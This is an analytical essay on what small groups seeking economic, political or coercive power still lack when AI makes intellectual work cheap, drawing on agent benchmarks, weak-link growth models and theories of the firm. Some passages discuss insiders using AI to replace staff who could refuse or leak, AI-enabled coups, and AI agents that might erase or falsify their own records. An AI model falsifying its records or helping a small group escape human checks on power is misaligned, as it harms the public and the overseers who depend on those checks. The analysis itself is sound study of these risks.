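# What Small Groups Seeking Power Still Lack When AI Makes Intellectual Work Cheap

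## What AI makes cheap and what power also requires

Banks, newspapers, political parties and armies have always had to employ people to think, such as clerks, analysts, lawyers, planners and engineers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good part of that intellectual work, including writing, analysis, planning and programming, at a small fraction of its former cost. Intellectual work that AI supplies this cheaply can be called cheap cognition. With it, a handful of people can produce documents, software and plans on a scale that once took hundreds of staff.

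A handful of people with AI may still be unable to do what an organization of hundreds did. An organization of that size usually also has money, a licence, a reputation and the ability to survive a lawsuit. Some of these advantages come largely from intellectual work, so AI may make them easier to get too. Others seem quite different, and it is hard to tell which are which.

### What agents can do for a small team at the end of 2026

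The products that matter most are agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, operating software and revising their output as they go. The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure of what they can do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the company Scale AI from real freelance commissions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count how often the agent's is at least as good.

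The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The table on its page about the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

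The average project in the index took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $580. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and at $150 for Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8%, a buyer who spent $150 on every attempt would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the professional charged. At 41.3%, the buyer would pay about $360. Both figures are upper bounds, since many runs cost less than the cap, and individual projects vary widely around the averages. Still, the figures suggest that this kind of intellectual work became cheap quite recently, and that it did so because agents began to succeed more often.

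Agents also work at a scale no small team could staff. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on an ill-defined engineering job for days while coordinating hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents doing well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

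AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Agents can also be expensive, and some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A team of three that wanted to work that way would first need a rich backer.

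In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the usual charts greatly overstate how long a job one can safely hand to AI. Extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that by September 2026 the best model could complete tasks of 26.7 human hours with 80% reliability. OpenAI's data on work inside the company imply a figure 133 times smaller, or about 12 minutes. When Naam compares comparable models, the ratio is still 33. The objection is serious, but 80% is a demanding bar, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose model leads the Remote Labor Index. Task length may also be a poor measure of what AI can do. The Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

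For a small group, AI's more telling weakness is in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In one new task, models had to design tests that METR's staff would want to use. The staff found none of the tests useful, according to a second-hand summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The weakness is shrinking, however. According to the same summary, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

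Checking is also hard to delegate, so a group of five that commissions five hundred drafts overnight still has only five people who can decide which to approve. For one architectural commission, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Someone has to open the model to catch this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to check such work and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%.

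### Power, and two kinds of group that seek it

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) argue in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* that when output becomes abundant, scarcity moves to whatever the output depends on, including electricity, water and grid connections, as well as attention, trust and accountability. The article is an opinion column about profit margins by two private-equity investors and a pricing adviser. Its advice to find out who holds whatever is scarce also applies to seeking power, but some of the things power requires can't be bought.

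Power is the ability to make many other people carry out one's decisions or live under them, whether through markets, law, persuasion or force. Drafting a complete tax code does not in itself give someone this ability, whereas a finance minister exercises considerable power by changing a single tax rate.

Power is usually divided into three forms. Economic power works through ownership and payment. The owner of a port decides which ships may use it, and an employer decides what its employees work on. Political power is the ability to make rules that bind a community, or to decide who makes them, through offices, votes and persuasion. Coercive power rests on force and the threat of it. Each form can help a group gain the others, but inefficiently and unreliably. A well-funded campaign can lose, and soldiers who seize a ministry may find that its staff refuse to work for them. All three forms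 have so far needed the cooperation of large numbers of people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that this is true even for dictators.

A small group here means one to a few dozen people acting together. What such a group lacks depends heavily on where it starts.

An outside group, such as three founders of a company or twenty organizers of a protest movement, starts without control of any large institution. AI can do the work of the researchers, programmers and press officers that the group could never have afforded. The group must still get everything else from people who have no particular reason to provide it. For example, a bank must agree to open an account, a first customer must buy, and members must join.

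An inside group, such as a cabinet or the leaders of an AI company, already runs a large institution, with its accounts, buildings and legal authority. The leaders of an AI company also command computing power, but they have no police or electoral mandate. The extra thinking AI provides adds rather little to a ministry that already employs thousands of analysts. But an inside group is constrained by its staff, who can object, resign, leak or go slow. AI matters to an inside group mainly because it might replace these people, whereas an outside group has no such staff to replace.

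The line between the two is not always sharp. A party can cross it overnight by winning an election. Colonels who plot against their own government are hard to place because they command only part of an army. In such cases, it matters most which requirements the group has already met.

### The requirements

A bottleneck is a requirement that still limits what a group can achieve after its supply of cognition has grown. There are seven candidates:

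- Capital and physical assets: money to spend before any comes in, and the premises, machines, chips and electricity that it has to pay for.
- Legal standing and licences: the capacity to own property, sign contracts, sue and hold a bank account, together with official permission to work in regulated trades.
- Compliance and liability: the continuing work of showing that one obeys the rules, and the means to pay when one's actions harm somebody.
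- Trust: the willingness of customers, lenders and partners to rely on a group before they can verify what it tells them.
- Legitimacy: the belief of others that a person or body is entitled to decide, so that they comply without pay or threats.
- Enforcement: the ability to make decisions hold against people who resist them.
- Numbers of people: the votes, strikes, marches and refusals that count only because many separate persons take part.

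Several of these depend on recognition, which means that a state, court, bank or other established body treats a group as entitled to act. A licence is a written form of recognition, and an army gives a more consequential form when it takes orders from a new president.

### Three questions to ask of every bottleneck

The seven things a small group still lacks differ in how the group could get them. For each one, we can ask whether money can buy it, whether AI or robots can produce it, and whether it exists only because other people grant it.

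The question about money separates rich groups from poor ones. If a group could hire an accountant or rent a warehouse given enough money, then what it lacks is capital, and the next question is how it might raise it. But some purchases also require permission. Candelon and colleagues note that China refines about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics. A buyer whom Chinese authorities refuse cannot count on getting it by offering more.

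Small groups still need many people for physical work, but that may change as AI gets better at controlling robots. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of robot control, compared with 27.6% for the preceding version. Success in simulation is still some way from a robot that can stock a real warehouse, and how long small groups will need many workers depends partly on how long that gap lasts.

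Some kinds of power must be granted by other people, and AI cannot replace that grant by doing intellectual work. AI can draft a court judgment, perhaps a better one than the judge would have written, but the draft does not oblige a bailiff to seize anyone's goods. Software may also influence voters, but it cannot create another valid ballot, because a ballot is valid only if the electoral authorities and the public accept it.

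Bottlenecks for small groups seeking power are either transitional or durable. A transitional bottleneck lasts only until AI systems, robots, markets or rules catch up, as when machines can produce the missing item or soon will. A durable bottleneck depends on other people's choices, law or scarce physical things, so better or cheaper AI does not remove it by itself. A bottleneck is probably durable if the group needs other people's consent and cannot buy it. A bottleneck can also be durable even if a rich group can pay to get past it, because it remains in place for other groups.

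A single requirement can include both work that AI makes cheap and something that AI doesn't supply. In compliance, for example, filling in a regulator's forms is intellectual work, so AI should make it cheap. But the regulator may also require a named, licensed person to sign the forms and answer for errors, and a group would still need that person however well AI drafted the forms.

Rules are hard to classify because some are transitional bottlenecks and others are not. Some remain only because nobody has updated them since AI agents became competent, such as an office's requirement that applicants be human. Others exist because people decided that somebody must be answerable. A rule is a transitional bottleneck if the people who maintain it would drop it once AI did the job well. If they want a person whom a court can punish, they would keep the rule however competent the AI became.

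Most of the serious disagreement arises because consent matters only as long as the people who give it are needed. A general depends on soldiers who agree to obey, but if machines could do the soldiers' work, their refusal would no longer stop anything. Those who expect AI to remove several of the seven requirements generally reason this way. They can accept that nobody will ever manufacture consent and still predict that rulers or owners will need less of it. Others think the important consent comes from people whom no machine can replace in their role, such as voters, judges, creditors and foreign governments, and that large organizations will stay indispensable because they have spent decades accumulating such consent. Both could be right about different requirements, and a requirement that an inside group can meet might still stop an outside group.

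Several kinds of evidence are relevant here, and each has gaps where another is strong. Economic models, including weak-link models in which the scarcest input limits a whole chain of production, are only as reliable as their assumptions. Statistics on firms are broad but mostly cover companies founded before AI agents worked well. Statutes and rulings establish what the law allows today, though legislatures can change it. Field trials test agents in real businesses, but only a few at a time and for short periods. Experiments on trust isolate causes when little is at stake. Historical datasets on coups and protests cover high-stakes events, but in a world without AI. Case reports overrepresent groups that somebody noticed, and scenario analyses can address the future only through argument.

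## Production models: how a scarce input limits the gain from free cognition

Suppose two partners run a delivery company, and AI begins to do their route planning, bookkeeping and correspondence for almost nothing. At first they deliver more parcels because their vans waste less time. Once the routes are about as good as they can be, though, more planning doesn't help, and the partners need another van. A language school, by contrast, can substitute cheap cognition for buildings by teaching through software instead of renting classrooms.

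Economists express the difference with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. It appears as s in a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)X^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is output, C is cognition and X is all other inputs. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how important cognition is. If s is below one, C and X are complements, like routes and vans, and the scarcer one limits output. If s is above one, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

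Suppose a is 0.5 and X stays at 1. When s is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5). Raising C from 1 to 10 increases output from 1 to 1.82. Raising C to 100 increases output only to 1.98, and output never passes 2, because extra cognition can only shrink the term 0.5/C towards zero. When s is 2, output has no upper limit, and the same increases in C raise it to 4.3 and then to 30.

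| s | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

So two people could agree that cognition will become a hundred times more abundant, and one could still expect fifteen times as much output as the other. They might also disagree about X, which need not stay at 1. With s at 0.5 and C at 100, doubling X raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, while another tenfold increase in cognition adds less than 0.02. The dispute over whether bottlenecks will hold AI back is largely about the size of s and how fast X can grow.

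The formula also shows how income, and so economic power, is divided in a competitive market. With s at 0.5, raising C from 1 to 100 cuts cognition's share of income from a half to about 1%, and nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the vans. With s at 2, the same increase raises cognition's share to 91%.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what a low s would mean for the American economy. They treat production as a large set of necessary tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. They set s at 0.3 because one task can do little to replace another, so a task that lags behind the others is a weak link that limits total output.

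Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for such a low s. First, they argue that s between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, because the capital-labour figure also reflects firms' ability to move tasks from workers to machines. One survey of capital-labour estimates finds an average of 0.3, and two recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Second, the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If s were above one, one would expect the extra computing to take a growing share.

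They fit the model to the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and to five industries separately. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. When a firm first hands a task to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the firm gains nothing at first. It gains later because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. If firms had automated nothing beyond what machines already did in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed.

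These historical figures are rather uncertain. To estimate how much machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list an industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one. They themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation went at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The model's best-known result relies much less on history. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share k of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − k))^(s/(1 − s)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2% with s at 0.5, and by less than 1% with s at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put the tasks of all cognitive workers at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity at those tasks would raise output by 18% with s at 0.3, by 50% with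 s at 0.5, and to more than three times its present level with s at 0.75. Even if AI became infinitely productive at tasks making up 95% of GDP, output would rise only by a factor of about 3.6 with s at 0.3.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents the same ideas to a wider audience. In one of its calculations, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19%, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The formula gives 19% if s is 0.2 and 35% if s is 0.3, so a small change in s, which is uncertain, nearly doubles the gain.

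Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. One version assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth then rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. But in a case between these two, where the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth would eventually approach 19% a year.

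The other version lets machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income here means that growth speeds up without bound in the equations. Nobody expects to collect it.)

The numbers have changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two gave in February 2026, gives machines' rate of improvement as 5% a year faster than people's, compared with 3.6 points in the March paper. Jones's slides for a May talk with the same title as the essay show the fast version reaching 13% growth. The delay of several decades appears in every version, but its exact length is very uncertain.

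### Intelligence and physical work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI could in principle take over any task. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate tasks that can be done at a distance from those that need a body in a particular place. Their physical sector includes surgery, classroom teaching and live advocacy in court, which take a great deal of thought but also require somebody to be there.

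The two sectors then combine through the same kind of formula as above. Kording and Marinescu have no direct measurement of s, so they use 0.6, a value from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing. At that value intelligence saturates, meaning that output approaches a ceiling set by the physical sector, however fast AI grows. The ceiling can rise somewhat without new robots, because people who lose desk work move into physical work. If the sectors were substitutes instead, there would be no ceiling.

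The argument for saturation rests partly on evidence from early chatbots, which by late 2024 saved American workers an estimated 1.4% of their time. This evidence is weak because the savings could also be small if the tools weren't yet very good, and these were chatbots, not agents that can finish a project. The borrowed elasticity is a more basic problem, since the way machines and their operators combine may be a poor guide to how AI and physical work combine.

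### Could the limit lift sooner?

Kording and Marinescu hope to move the debate from outcomes to parameters, and most objections to weak-link models are indeed about parameters. One objection is that s may rise, because firms reorganize around whatever is cheap, as the language school did. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts more generally that parameters fitted to the last forty years will still hold with AI. Scientists with AI may combine earlier work more easily and waste fewer experiments, and either change would speed up discovery.

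But firms have had half a century to reorganize around cheap computing, and the income share of computers still suggests an s below one. Firms can also reverse a reorganization. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store because customers valued the hospitality. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones suggests that society may insist that a human run every company or check the AI's decisions. That person would be the bottleneck, however good the AI became.

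Automation may also reach the weak links much sooner than the simulations assume. The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's reasoning but expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once no weak link depends on human labour, the low elasticity between tasks matters little, and the remaining limits will be things like energy. Coey adds that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks from a single stock, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck, where it is most profitable, so X could grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research.

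Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning growth without bound, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a model in which machines take over all tasks in the long run even though the tasks are complements. An s below one therefore doesn't by itself show that a bottleneck will last.

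Several limits could keep AI and robotics from improving "fast enough". AI research has weak links too, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data among them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes up the debate over s as it applies to research effort and the computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a million automated researchers help only if the work divides into a million useful pieces. Robots add further delay because their prices fall more slowly than those of AI. Kording and Marinescu note that the price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, while the price of a given AI task has lately halved about every six months.

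The historical data are also open to criticism. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much and well before the recent jump in Remote Labor Index scores. They respond that the fast version already assumes a sharp break with the past, and that electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without moving American growth far from 2%. But Jones doesn't regard this history as decisive. In the San Francisco talk, he called another stretch of 2% growth the worst case and said he expected AI to change things profoundly within 25 years.

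The evidence that s is below one today is fairly good. It comes from estimates for several countries and from the unusual history of computers. The simulated delay is much less well supported, because it assumes that machines will take over the remaining tasks at roughly a historical pace, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Building and damaging

The weak links that slow down anyone building something may help anyone who wants to break it. With s at 0.5 in the worked example, an unlimited supply of one input can at most double output, while removing that input reduces output to zero. With s at 2, removing it would still leave a quarter of the output.

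Jones concludes that the large benefits of AI will come only after machines have dealt with nearly all the weak links, whereas an attacker needs to damage only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering adds little to GDP by itself, but somebody could misuse it to attack the financial system.

A small outside group could become able to stop an institution long before it could run one, but this asymmetry has limits. A harmful project, like a productive one, is a chain of tasks and can fail at a step that AI doesn't help with. Its targets keep reserves, repair damage and use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Being able to disrupt an institution also gives a group only limited power over it. A group that could close a port for a week still couldn't schedule its ships or make its crane drivers come to work. It might win a concession by threatening to close the port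 again, if the owners believed the threat and the police hadn't already found the group.

### From output to power

These models describe how much an economy produces, and they don't include voters, judges or soldiers. The claim that power works the same way needs a separate argument.

In some cases the analogy is close. A campaign with superb leaflets and nobody to deliver them is like the company with perfect routes and no vans. But the formula assumes that a little more X always brings a little more output, and many requirements of power are all or nothing. A group that meets only half the conditions for a banking licence doesn't get one. Power is also relative in a way that output isn't. If two rival parties both get a hundred times more cognition, both may write better programmes, but the number of seats in parliament stays the same.

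The models may also overstate how much a scarce input limits a single group. A country can't suddenly double its stock of vans, but the two partners can buy a competitor's if they can raise the money. So one small firm can grow very fast at the expense of others even while the national X grows slowly. How easily it can do so depends partly on what established firms own and coordinate, which an aggregate like X doesn't measure.

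Finally, the estimates of s come from factories and national accounts, so they don't measure how well persuasive writing substitutes for a reputation, or legal analysis for a court's willingness to hear the case. The claim that cognition and legitimacy are complements requires evidence about legitimacy.

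## Theories of the firm: what large organizations supply besides intellectual work

The two partners with the delivery company could, in principle, run it without employees or vans of their own. They could hire drivers by the trip, rent vans by the hour and buy route plans from whoever makes the best ones. Most companies don't work like this, and economists have disagreed for almost ninety years about why. AI removes much of the reason for large firms if they exist mainly to organize intellectual work, but if they exist for something else, a small group with AI may still lack it.

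### Markets and managers

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each deal. An employer replaces most of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. But managing has costs too, and managers may make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it on the market.

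Arranging work on the market and managing it inside a firm both consist largely of intellectual work, such as searching, bargaining and supervising, so AI should reduce the cost of both. Suppose a job costs $100 to arrange on the market and $80 to manage inside the firm. If AI cuts the market cost to $20 and the internal cost to $30, the firm should start buying the job from outsiders. If it cuts them to $30 and $20 instead, the firm should keep doing the job in-house. We therefore can't tell from Coase's theory whether AI will make firms smaller or larger.

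Coase also described a cost unrelated to intellectual work. A sales tax falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. He doubted that such rules had created firms, but they will favour large firms as long as they stay in force, however easy bargaining becomes.

The theory that AI affects most directly treats a firm as a way to save experts' time. Workers handle routine problems and pass only the ones they can't solve to experts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to such a model. If AI knows about as much as the workers, it takes over routine work and some people move up to solving hard problems. If it knows as much as the experts, some people move from hard problems to routine work.

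In their model, an expert with AI may not need a large staff. If helping with one problem takes her half as long as a worker spends on a job, she can support three or four AI workers that solve 42.5% of their problems alone, or about 13 that solve 85%. Her time is still limited, but a small group can increasingly perform this function of a large firm for itself.

### Hold-up and ownership

Oliver Williamson, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, thought firms existed largely to protect specialized investments, which are worth much less outside the relationship they were made for (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2016). Once a supplier has bought a machine that makes parts for only one customer, the customer can demand a lower price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Bringing both sides into one firm can prevent it, though Williamson was less clear about the drawbacks of integration beyond bureaucracy.

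AI could reduce hold-up by drafting contracts that cover more situations, but probably can't eliminate it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If ash turns out to be the problem ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge a lot to switch to low-ash coal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect contracts to stay incomplete even between machines, partly because the machines create new situations to cover.

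Hart developed his theory with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore. They define ownership as residual control rights, the right to decide how to use an asset when no contract covers the situation. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this right can be worth. Suppose five engineers use AI to design a better medical pump, and only one factory has the machines to build it. A production run would bring in $10 million and cost the factory $4 million, leaving $6 million to share. The factory could instead earn $1 million from its ordinary work. Before the run, the engineers must spend $3 million adapting the design to the factory's machines, and they lose this money if the factory doesn't build the pump. The project is worthwhile because it yields $3 million after the adaptation, which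 is more than the $1 million from ordinary work.

Assume that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. Once the engineers have spent their $3 million, an agreement raises the income available from $1 million to $6 million, and each side gets half of the extra $5 million. The factory owner ends up with $3.5 million. The engineers get $2.5 million, half a million less than they spent. If they expect this, they won't start, and nobody will build the pump.

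The engineers could avoid this by buying the factory first. For simplicity, assume the factory lasts for only one run. The owner would accept anything above $1 million, and the engineers could afford anything below $3 million. At a price of $2 million, they would collect the full $6 million and keep $1 million after all their costs.

Buying the factory doesn't help, however, if its manager is the only person who can make the machines work accurately enough. If he left, the engineers would get only the $1 million from ordinary work, so he can threaten to leave and bargain for half of the extra $5 million. Even if they paid only $1 million for the factory, they would lose half a million dollars, the same as before. Hart likewise argues that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable.

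| Situation | Engineers' final gain ($ million) | Gain of factory owner or manager ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owner, only one suitable factory | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Separate owner who can copy the design with AI | −1.4 | 4.4 |
| Separate owners, two suitable factories | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Engineers buy the factory for $2 million, manager replaceable | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Engineers buy the factory for $1 million, manager irreplaceable | −0.5 | 3.5 |

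Cheap intellectual work could change the split in either direction. If the factory owner can get an equally good design from AI for $0.2 million, he can pay for the adaptation himself and still earn $2.8 million without the engineers. Unless a patent stops him, this stronger bargaining position reduces the engineers' share of the run from $2.5 million to $1.6 million. But AI might also help the engineers design a pump that a second factory can build equally well. The factories would then compete for the work until each was willing to do it for about the $1 million it could earn elsewhere.

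AI could also learn the manager's skills, which would make the factory worth buying. In general, AI helps the owners of scarce assets when it makes people replaceable, and it helps designers when it makes the assets replaceable.

The project could also go ahead under a contract that described the adaptation work precisely enough for a court to check. The factory owner could then pay $1 million of the cost in advance, and both sides would gain. Hart accepts this, so his theory applies only where some important investment is too hard to write into a contract. AI may make such investments rarer by documenting work more thoroughly.

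A small group that can't afford the factory needs an investor, and investors often want control as well as profits. Hart explains that a contract can't rule out every way managers might waste or divert an investor's money. He cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture capital contracts. These contracts often give investors control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, so the engineers might lose control of their factory after a bad year.

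Theorists disagree about how important ownership is. Maskin and Tirole argued that people can write contracts that cover even events they can't describe in advance, as long as they can foresee how much they might gain or lose. According to a profile of Hart on VoxEU, this argument led him to abandon the idea of residual control rights in nearly all his recent work. Such contracts are elaborate and rare in practice. If AI agents could make them workable, owning the factory would matter less, but this is speculative.

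Economists also disagree about what an owner controls. Hart notes that Coase and Williamson emphasized an employer's authority over people, whereas he emphasizes control over physical and other non-human assets. Replacing people with AI removes much of a firm's purpose if the firm is mainly a way to direct people, but makes its owner more powerful if the firm is mainly a collection of assets.

### A lasting name and a separate pool of assets

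David Kreps, in his 1990 essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, described how a firm can hold a reputation for longer than any one person's career. Suppose a builder who will retire next year could save $200,000 by using poor materials on her last contract. If she works under her own name, her reputation will soon be worthless to her. But if she owns a firm whose good name she could sell for $300,000, and buyers would find out about the poor materials, cheating would cost her more than it saved. Customers then have as much reason to trust her last contract as her earlier ones.

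AI can help a new firm do good work and answer complaints quickly, but it can't give the firm a history of keeping its promises. Building that history takes time, although a group with money can buy an established name.

Better records might let new firms earn trust faster. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that records of past behaviour help strangers cooperate because future partners can punish anyone who cheats. They also warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records unless someone builds secure ones. In that case, an established firm's familiar name could become more valuable.

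The law gives firms another advantage, which Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman emphasized in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000). It keeps a firm's assets out of reach of its owners' personal creditors, a protection lawyers now call entity shielding. If one of a company's ten shareholders goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's machines. A bank that lends to the company can therefore examine the company's finances and ignore the shareholders' private debts.

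Hansmann and Kraakman argued that owners could hardly protect a firm's assets from their personal creditors by contract, because each owner would have to persuade every such creditor to give up any claim on the assets. AI could draft all the waivers, but some creditors would refuse to sign, and a pedestrian whom an owner injures next year can't have signed one in advance. The protection therefore has to come from law, but even a company with two shareholders gets it.

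### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

Hart's theory also explains why firms don't buy everything they depend on. A mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can veto her ideas or take part of the gain. This weaker incentive has helped keep firms small, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will make it matter less.

One example is a chain of cafés. A local manager who owns her café has a strong incentive to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would still benefit from knowing this if she left the chain. If her knowledge can't be passed on, local ownership works better. But AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can use, so headquarters could own and coordinate the cafés without losing what the managers know.

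In the model with two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if L > 1 + 3A. L is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. A, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. If A is 0.2, central ownership is certain to produce more when coordination makes her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

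The condition also depends on how much information headquarters can handle. If it can handle K of N cafés, the condition becomes L > (N/K)(1 + A(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and A still at 0.2, L must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle only five of them. If AI lets it handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win below the thresholds.

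Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They point out that in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. These cases show that information technology can centralize decisions, but chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. They are also weak evidence about AI that could give a local shop its own expert planner.

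A firm that is large in this sense could have very few decision-makers. It might own thousands of shops that a dozen people at headquarters direct through AI. This would greatly increase the power of an inside group, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralization could lead to political centralization.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI may instead move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market and manage supply chains, while the local work is often already in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and she might then leave the franchise. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.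 He expects many people to have access to AI, especially if several developers keep competing.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also pass headquarters' knowledge to local owners, but they still expect centralization to win where businesses depend heavily on one another, because somebody has to coordinate them. So the disagreement is partly about where the valuable knowledge is now, which probably varies by industry, and partly about whether coordination requires common ownership. Goldfarb points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics and payments to independent sellers. But these sellers depend on a platform they don't own, and its owner can change the rules in ways their contracts don't cover.

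Hadfield and Koh give further reasons to expect large firms. Human organizations become harder to run as they grow, because people communicate slowly and may shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. Firms may also learn from their agents' work and copy each improvement to all of them. In one model Hadfield and Koh describe, falling organizational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

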